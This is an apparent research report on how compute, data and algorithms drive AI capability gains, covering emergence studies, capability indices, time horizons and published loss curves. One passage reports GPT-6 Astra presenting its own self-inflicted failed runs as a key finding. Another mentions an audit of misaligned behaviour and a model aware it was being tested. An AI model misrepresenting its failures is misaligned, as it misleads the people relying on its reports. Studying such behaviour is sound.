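Training starts from random numbers and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both, and most scaling studies train only one model of each size, with one seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing.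 The share that mostly succeeded rose gradually with size. Anyone who had trained only one model of each size could have seen a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on luck.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted part of each answer, so strict scoring does not fully explain them. But the results also count against the idea that an ability appears at one fixed scale, because the first successes came in models well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

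For a more realistic test, they made 80 versions of Alibaba's small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, each with different random numbers in part of its final layers, and trained each one on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most versions couldn't answer in the required format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% all 80 scored at about the level of guessing or better. A model three times the size reached that level with only 10%, so more of the right data had much the same effect as a bigger model. The skill was modest, mostly answering in the right format. Still, the training loss showed no such split, so loss alone would not have been enough to tell which versions had the skill.

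In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied when abilities appear during training, using Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds. When a model learned it, the probability it gave to the right answer jumped from almost zero between one saved copy and the next.

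Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier words a model uses. They imposed the attention patterns from a copy saved just after the leap on the copy saved just before it. The earlier copy then showed most of the ability, so the main obstacle had been learning which words to use.

If abilities at the frontier arise in this way, a compute lead raises the odds of having a given ability but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose that an ability appears in 80% of the leader's training runs and 30% of the follower's. If each trains one model, there is a 56% chance that only the leader has the ability and a 6% chance that only the follower does. Three attempts would raise the follower's chance to 66%, but few developers can afford to repeat a frontier training run. In these experiments, luck mattered less for any one ability as the models grew. But the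 newest abilities at the frontier may always be ones that models are only just able to learn.

### Sudden gains from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce even sharper jumps. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen model write programs that sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. They had invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen solutions. It failed every one of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each.

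Sun and colleagues trained a model to write programs. When they rewarded only perfect programs, the model learned nothing, because it never wrote one. Rewarding it for each test a program passed raised its partial score for about 100 training steps, but fewer than one program in 10,000 was perfect. In another run, they started with partial rewards and then switched to rewarding only perfect programs. Less than 1% of programs were perfect for about 450 steps after the switch, but the rate then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

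The partial-credit score was a poor predictor of when the model would solve the puzzles, because it rose and levelled off long before then. The order of the rewards also mattered more than the amount of training. A leader that rewarded only perfect programs could have used far more compute than a follower that knew the right order, and still been unable to solve the puzzles. The detailed results come from one family of puzzles, though Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern with other models and other kinds of problem.

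### Why the efficiency multiplier is not one number

Training experiments show how much the efficiency multiplier in effective compute depends on model size and on the baseline used for comparison.

Patel and Han (2026) separated the contributions of data and model design in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of the two. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers were drawing on the whole web and using trained classifiers to pick out the most useful text. Because the training data varied, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss.

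At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as using 12 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in models had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. This is slower than the 2.8 times a year that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Everything in the experiment was public, so any follower could have obtained the whole gain without inventing anything.

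Patel and Han doubt that the same split holds for large models. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal, while a large one can train on plenty of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering can even do harm at large scale, because it leaves so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't measure.

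*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced, at different scales. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times. The study estimates that all the improvements it could account for between 2012 and 2023 gave a total gain of about 20-fold for a training run of 10^16 FLOP and 3,360-fold for one of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

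Two developers who adopted the same inventions could therefore have gained very different amounts. The larger developer's lead would have grown 168-fold without any extra chips if measured against the algorithms of 2012, but it would equal the ratio of their physical compute if measured against the algorithms that both now use. The second measure is more useful for comparing rivals because it shows how much more compute the follower would need to catch up.

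Measured rates of progress also depend on the architecture chosen as the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary Transformers, they are always about twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. The choice of baseline also affects forecasts of self-accelerating research, although Davidson expects that effect to be small.

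The scale-dependence of a method's benefit matters most when the leader keeps the method secret. A follower still using LSTMs would have needed about eight times the compute to match a small Transformer, but hundreds of times the compute to match a large one. The follower's disadvantage would have grown as the leader scaled up, even if the leader invented nothing more.

### From small models to the frontier

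Patel and Han's largest training runs used one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* trained models with at most 29 million parameters, so its figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. The paper also acknowledges that better tuning might have improved the LSTMs.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how far such extrapolation can go. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, and the laws predicted the loss of models up to about ten times larger. For still larger models, laws fitted to different samples of the same experiments gave very different predictions. Predictions at that scale depend mainly on the irreducible loss, and the losses of small models are too far above it to reveal its value.

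Small models are also unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256. Trying too few combinations can therefore make a good method look bad. Even a developer with few chips can try many combinations on small models, since training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training 65,536 models with 4 million.

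Experiments on small models can still miss methods that help only large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large models better. A follower that could test only small models would reject such a method, while a leader with more compute could discover that it improves large ones.

The abilities gained from more compute can be hard to predict. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was the cause and proposed a different one. Wei and colleagues report that PaLM later did better than chance with essentially the same design and about eight times as much compute.

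Small experiments are also harder to interpret when they test changes to the training data. Lourie and colleagues rely on other researchers' earlier finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same data. When the data changes, a lower loss in a small model no longer shows that a larger one will be more capable. This seriously limits what a developer can learn from small models, because better data was the bigger source of progress in Patel and Han's experiment.

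## Comparisons across many models and the limits of benchmark scores

Researchers can avoid extrapolating from small models by comparing models that developers have already released. But these models differ in size, data, design and release date all at once, so researchers have to separate the effects of these differences statistically.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions, and adjusted the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. They estimated training compute as six operations per parameter per token of training text. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering.

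### How much of a score compute explains

The regression works with odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A score of 50% means odds of 1, and a score of 80% means odds of 4. The logarithm of the odds is a sum of several influences:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = b0 + b·log10(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, C is its training compute and b0 is a constant. The period term captures progress that all developers shared. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantages (its "secret sauce"), such as better data or engineering. The remainder is everything particular to one model. Mertens and colleagues estimate b at 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2.

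Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores and the remainder for 47%, so training compute alone is a weak predictor of a model's score. Compute matters far more at the frontier. The top score was 30% in the first year of the data, from Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 85% at the end, from OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first score and 88% of the second to compute, which they summarise as 80–90% of frontier performance.

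By Mertens and colleagues' figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so the extra compute added 2.9, more than the total rise of 2.5 between the two models. Shared progress added another 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5 did worse for its size than Llama 2 70B, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

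That conclusion depends on a few models whose compute is uncertain. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the study uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP. This is 40 times the 10^26 FLOP ceiling that Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models, so it may well be too high. If the estimate is ten times too high, compute added 2.1 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, but would still be the largest influence.

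Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and again found that compute dominated. The best model in that analysis, DeepSeek V3, scored 73%. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. The study's estimate of V3's compute, 10^25.8 FLOP, appears to count all 671 billion. Counting only the 37 billion gives about an eighteenth as much. With b still at 0.79, extra compute would then explain about a quarter of V3's improvement over Llama 2 70B, instead of about four-fifths. The claim that scale drives the frontier is therefore less secure than the repeat analysis suggests, and Anthropic's later account attributes more of the progress to algorithms.

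### Efficiency between and within developers

The same regression can express any advantage as a multiple of compute. Dividing an effect on the log-odds by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have had the same effect. At equal compute, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

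Differences between developers were larger. Nvidia and Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much, though its figure would be higher if the study had not overcounted V3's compute. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are between about 9 and 13 times, but the study included so few models from each that these frontier companies could have had no advantage.

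Models from the same developer also differed widely. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the spread was 186-fold. Scores rise slowly with compute, so a moderate difference in score corresponds to a large multiple of compute. The 41-fold spread is equivalent to one model scoring 65% and another 35% with the same compute. Some of that spread must also come from specialisation, since a model tuned for writing code may do badly on exam questions and so count as inefficient.

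The study also undercounts the compute behind some of the efficient models. The smallest model from a major developer to pass 15% on MMLU-Pro was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used a fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan-UL2, the first model to pass that level. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. The study counts only the compute used in this last stage. A follower with access to a leader's finished model could save compute in the same way, but the method is little help to a leader with no better model to copy.

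### Correlation and cause

The coefficient of 0.79 doesn't measure what a strategist would like to know, which is the effect of giving a follower ten times as many chips and changing nothing else. Developers that can afford more chips also tend to hire more researchers, buy better data and do more post-training. The developer term removes advantages that a company gives to all its models, but the estimated effect of compute still includes any advantages the company reserves for its largest model.

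The quality of a method can also affect how much compute it gets. Developers usually try out methods on small models and spend their largest budgets on the ones that worked. They may also shelve large models that disappoint, which would leave the successful ones in the data. Both practices would make the effect of compute look larger than it is, while random errors in the compute estimates would make it look smaller. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

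The coefficient also differs between groups of models. Among the ten major developers, it was 1.10 for the smaller half of their models and 0.47 for the larger half, where ten times the compute multiplies the odds by only 1.6. Comparing models of different sizes within one family, as Whitfill and colleagues did for time horizons, is closer to an experiment because the training method stays nearly the same.

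The 80–90% figure is also easy to misapply to rivals. It is the share of a top model's score that the regression attributes to compute, and it is based on two models released about a year and a half apart. Two rivals that release models in the same month may have used similar amounts of compute, and any gap between those models would then come from something else.

### The same lead at different points on the scale

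Even if the coefficient is exactly right, the effect of a compute lead on scores depends on how hard the test is. The table shows how ten times the compute changes scores when the coefficient is 0.79.

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Follower's errors per 1,000 questions | Leader's errors per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 980 | 957 |
| 50% | 69% | 500 | 312 |
| 95% | 98% | 50 | 23 |

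The lead adds 19 percentage points to the score in the middle of the scale, but only two or three near either end. Theory predicts this convergence for any bounded measure, and it begins well before either side reaches the maximum. The gap is smaller among large models, where the coefficient is 0.47. There, the leader scores 61% when the follower scores 50%, and 97% when the follower scores 95%.

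A gap of under three points is also hard to detect. On a test of 300 questions, two equally good models would differ by that much by chance about one time in twelve, if their mistakes are unrelated. Leading models score so near the maximum that the test no longer separates them, a problem called benchmark saturation.

The lead may be valuable even when a test is saturated. In the last row of the table, the leader makes fewer than half as many errors as the follower, which can make a large difference on long tasks.

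### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

One remedy is to combine many tests, so that some are always hard enough to separate the best models. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does this with a method that psychologists developed for exams. The formula is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope a, which psychologists call discrimination, sets how quickly scores rise as ability passes that point, so when the slope is steep, a slightly better model scores much higher.

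The abilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer adjusts them together until the formula reproduces the actual scores as closely as it can. An old model and a new one can be compared even if they have no test in common, provided that other models link them, such as a third model that has taken some of each one's tests. The scale's zero and unit size are arbitrary and are fixed by two reference points, which Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

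By September 2026 the leading models were well past that. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The effect of a two-point lead on scores depends on the benchmark. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.1, the formula predicts 52% for Astra and 48% for Fable. With a slope of 0.3, it predicts 57% and 43%. For a benchmark with that slope and a difficulty of 140, it predicts above 99.9% for both models.

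The formula uses the same S-shaped curve as the regression by Mertens and colleagues. If ten times the compute always adds the same amount to the log-odds, it also adds the same number of points to an index of this kind. A tenfold lead would then look equally large for weak and strong models. This removes the distortion in the table above, but the result depends on the curve that the designers chose.

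### Whether an index can show how much better a model is

In the August 2026 essay that compared AI scores with degrees Celsius, Lewis argued that such scales can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. For example, suppose we define a model's "strength" so that it doubles with every ten points on the index. The formula can be rewritten to use strength instead of ability and still predict the same benchmark scores, so no test result can favour one scale over the other.

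The two scales nevertheless differ on which advance was larger. The index rose 20 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and 16 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so the earlier advance looks larger. On the strength scale, if Sonnet is 1, GPT-5 is 4 and Astra is about 12. The later advance, about 8, then looks more than twice as large as the earlier one, which is 3.

Lewis accepts that other reasonable curves would produce much the same index. A more serious worry is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new tests have steeper slopes than old ones, steady progress can look like acceleration. The fitting method can distinguish faster progress from steeper tests only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape, which is only roughly true of real benchmarks.

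Lewis thinks this may have happened in 2024, when progress on the index seemed to speed up. Developers introduced reasoning models that year, but researchers also introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. The slopes of these new benchmarks are about one and a half times as steep as those of the older ones. METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same point, as models moved from very short tasks to longer ones, which also seem to separate models more sharply. The two measures may therefore share a flaw, which would make their agreement weak evidence that progress really sped up.

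Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit, but capability need not be proportional to them either. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined, which Lewis finds absurd. Counting doublings of the horizon instead doesn't fully solve the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

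The best reply to Lewis is that a scale without equal units can still be useful if it helps us make good predictions. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early results on four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later models' results. On three of the four measures, including the index and time horizons, the best fit for prediction was a pair of straight lines, with a steeper line for reasoning models than for non-reasoning models.

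The fourth measure, an index based on the machine-learning test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Lewis's account would explain this, because WeirdML is a single test whose slope did not change. Epoch AI suggests instead that developers had not trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. The results fit both explanations.

Comparisons between rivals may also be more reliable than the figures for either one. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies both rivals' horizons by the same factor does not change the ratio between them.

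The index can predict other test results without accurately predicting performance on useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from the index with those that OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The difference may arise partly because everyday work includes vague or impossible requests, which test designers try to remove.

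Lewis's objection matters less for a threshold capability. A defender needs to know whether an attacker's model can break into a particular network, and a direct test can show this without any general scale. But the objection does rule out treating a two-point lead on an index as a fixed amount of military or economic advantage.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

Direct tests work only while some tasks remain too hard for the best models. Most of the tasks METR originally used to estimate time horizons took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Opus 4.6 then reached an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test was nearly saturated by then and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

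The top of that range is about twelve times the bottom. The figures in Fogelson and colleagues' simulation imply an exponent of 0.49, at which a twelvefold difference in horizon corresponds to roughly a 170-fold difference in effective compute. A test this imprecise could easily miss a tenfold lead in effective compute.

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both kinds are expensive, because timing a month-long task means paying someone to work on it for a month, and an open-ended task needs a person to judge the result. Models did worse on tasks that called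 for judgment. METR's staff found little or nothing of use in the AI evaluations that models designed, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The index compared with real work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

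In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, and again none met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that top the index. A high index score therefore did not mean that a model could do the work to that standard.

Rankings also vary with the kind of work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite poor results in software engineering. A buyer or a government would need to know which tasks it cared about to tell which developer was ahead.

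A model that scores higher on Epoch AI's tasks but still falls short of the standard can't replace anyone, though it probably saves staff some corrections. But Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch AI partly automated that step and removed it from the test. Removing tasks once models can do them keeps the average score down, so the average can stay at 65% while models take over more work.

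## OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of training loss and capability

Benchmarks stop distinguishing between models once the models can answer the hardest questions, but pretraining loss keeps falling as long as models get better at predicting text. Leading developers almost never published their loss figures until 22 November 2026, when Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released them for the company's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. Outsiders can use both records to check how closely capability follows loss in the most advanced models.

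### OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI published results for 13 released models and one unreleased model on the same held-out sample of its own code. The figures are for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to a choice among 2.1.

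Most of the fall in log-perplexity came in 2026. Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on the fitting method, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took OpenAI's figures as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped improving.

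If effective compute grows steadily, a power law predicts a slowdown instead. Either OpenAI's effective compute grew much faster in 2026 than before, or the measurement changed.

There are some reasons to doubt the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase relays a concern that the figures may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has about twice as many distinct tokens, so each token can hold more text. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so uncorrected figures would hide some of the progress made in 2024. But the change came too early to explain a steep fall in 2026. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample is small.

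Even if the curve is accurate, it doesn't show how large the advance was, because nobody knows the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code. With the exponent of 0.155 used in the earlier examples, the fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra corresponds to about 6 times as much effective compute if the irreducible loss is 0.3, but about 240 times as much if it is 0.65. Outsiders therefore can't convert a gap in published loss into a compute lead.

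### Why capability scores show no matching break

If lower loss always brought the same gain in ability, capability indices should also have turned sharply upwards in 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no such break in Epoch AI's index or its own. Epoch AI says the frontier of its index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. The figures below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, a 2026 report in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

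| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

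Loss fell steeply during 2026, but the index rose less than expected from the older models. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss 0.028 lower, and neither was a reasoning model. At that rate, the fall of 0.141 between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points, but the index rose by only 27.

METR researchers proposed an explanation in a note of 5 December. METR's notes get less review than its reports. As Techkoll describes the explanation, models differ in how well they use many output tokens. On a hard problem, a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens, in which it can try several approaches and correct its mistakes. It can get better at this without getting better at predicting OpenAI's code. Both indices allow models to write at length, so their scores reflect both skills. OpenAI's gains before 2026 could have come mostly from better use of output tokens,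 and its later gains more from better prediction.

This explanation depends on a coincidence, unless the index responds only weakly to loss. For the index to keep rising steadily while base models improved several times as fast, the gains from output tokens must have slowed at about the same time, and by about enough to offset the faster improvement. Researchers could test the idea by making models answer without written reasoning. If METR's researchers are right, scores on such a test should show a break in 2026. According to 机器之心, OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which is already a hint of this.

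Progress within each company has also been less steady than progress at the frontier. In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic then caught up and took the lead, so the frontier sped up only once. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, but that Anthropic got it later. In its study of Anthropic, METR instead attributes most of the company's speed-up to AI's help with research.

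### A two-year backlog

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's sudden fall in loss, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the delayed improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, very close to the break in METR's fit. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply two years of accumulated methods and use chips it already had for a series of larger runs. gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, enough time for another very large run. gw considers this account of delayed improvements the leading explanation, not an established fact.

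A backlog would make the change of speed look much larger than it was. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, nearly twice METR's rate for the years before 2026 but only about a quarter of its rate afterwards. If a backlog explains the rest of the recent fall, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its stored improvements. OpenAI's unreleased model has a loss of 0.732, so progress had not stopped by November. But the chart makes this last step look steeper than it was, because it plots the released models at their release dates, often months after training, and the unreleased one at its evaluation date.

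Anthropic's record is a partial check because its loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. The shapes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, but their heights cannot.

In 机器之心's figures, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, an average of 0.020 a year. Claude Fable 5.2 later reached 0.237, which keeps the average fall since Claude 1 at about 0.02 a year. The evidence that loss is falling faster comes mainly from three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, with losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. Those figures imply a fall of about 0.05 a year, but three models over three months are not enough to establish a trend.

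A backlog at OpenAI can't explain a speed-up at Anthropic, so if Anthropic's speed-up is real, a shared cause such as AI's help with research becomes more likely. But Anthropic's change is so much smaller than OpenAI's that a backlog probably accounts for much of the sevenfold figure.

### Loss as a shared measure

Pachocki published the figures to support a safety proposal. Under it, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had reached set milestones in understanding and monitoring their models. According to 机器之心, the main reasons for choosing loss are that it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, is slow to saturate, and can give early signs of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, a stage that may carry risks of its own.

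Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and that the company expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. OpenAI linked the mathematics to 0.76 only after the results had appeared. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked in a comment relayed by Don't Worry About the Vase that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A strategist can therefore treat a rival's falling loss as a warning that new abilities are likely, but can't tell from it which abilities they will be.

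Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and supports sharing it, but objects to using it as the limit. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the argument that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit set between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

Developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan's examples, as reported by 机器之心, include changing how the learning rate declines at the end of training and training the model on a different objective. None of these changes has to weaken the finished product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model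 that never used the letter Z, though its loss on ordinary text would be poor. Lowering a score on a capability index is harder, because the developer must either make the product worse or lie about it.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models and heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. 机器之心 reports on an automated audit of four Claude models that had the same later training. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls the result preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most aware that it was being tested.

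Pachocki and Kaplan, the two chief scientists, disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki had already listed four difficulties: comparing developers, linking loss to practical tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. Kaplan would replace a single limit on loss with an index of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Kaplan has the better case when the aim is to judge a rival's strength, because armies and companies use finished models.

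### Whether scale or algorithms drove progress

In the same post, Kaplan argued that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. 机器之心 also reports a claim that a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any single training run, a limit that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed under. This appears to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who attributed 80–90% of frontier performance to scale.

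The share of progress attributed to compute depends on how much compute grew during the period studied, as well as on how much it helps. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, which end in March 2025, compute at the frontier rose about 5,000-fold, while the progress that all developers shared contributed a factor of 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about four-fifths of the combined growth. If a developer then stops increasing the compute in each run, every later gain must come from something else, even though ten times the compute could still help as much as before.

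But Kaplan's claim covers several years, so it overlaps with the earlier period. The choice of models explains some of the remaining conflict. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, so they missed gains like the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. They also relied on outside estimates of compute for some closed models. Faisal reports that outsiders have long overestimated how much compute Anthropic's largest models took to train. If the same is true of other companies, some of the gains that the regression attributed to scale came from better methods. Kaplan's evidence comes mostly from one company, which may be unusually efficient.

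The two sides also define their terms differently. Mertens and colleagues count the compute used in pretraining, and treat better data as part of a developer's or model's efficiency. Kaplan contrasts total training compute with algorithmic progress, apparently in a broad sense. In Patel and Han's small-scale experiments, improvements in data produced more than three times the gain from improvements in models, so a narrow definition of "algorithms" would leave out most of the gain. Reinforcement learning is just as hard to classify, because it is a method that also uses a lot of compute. When a method helps only in large runs, as in the cases Davidson describes, scale and algorithms produce the gain jointly, and there is no correct way to divide it between them.

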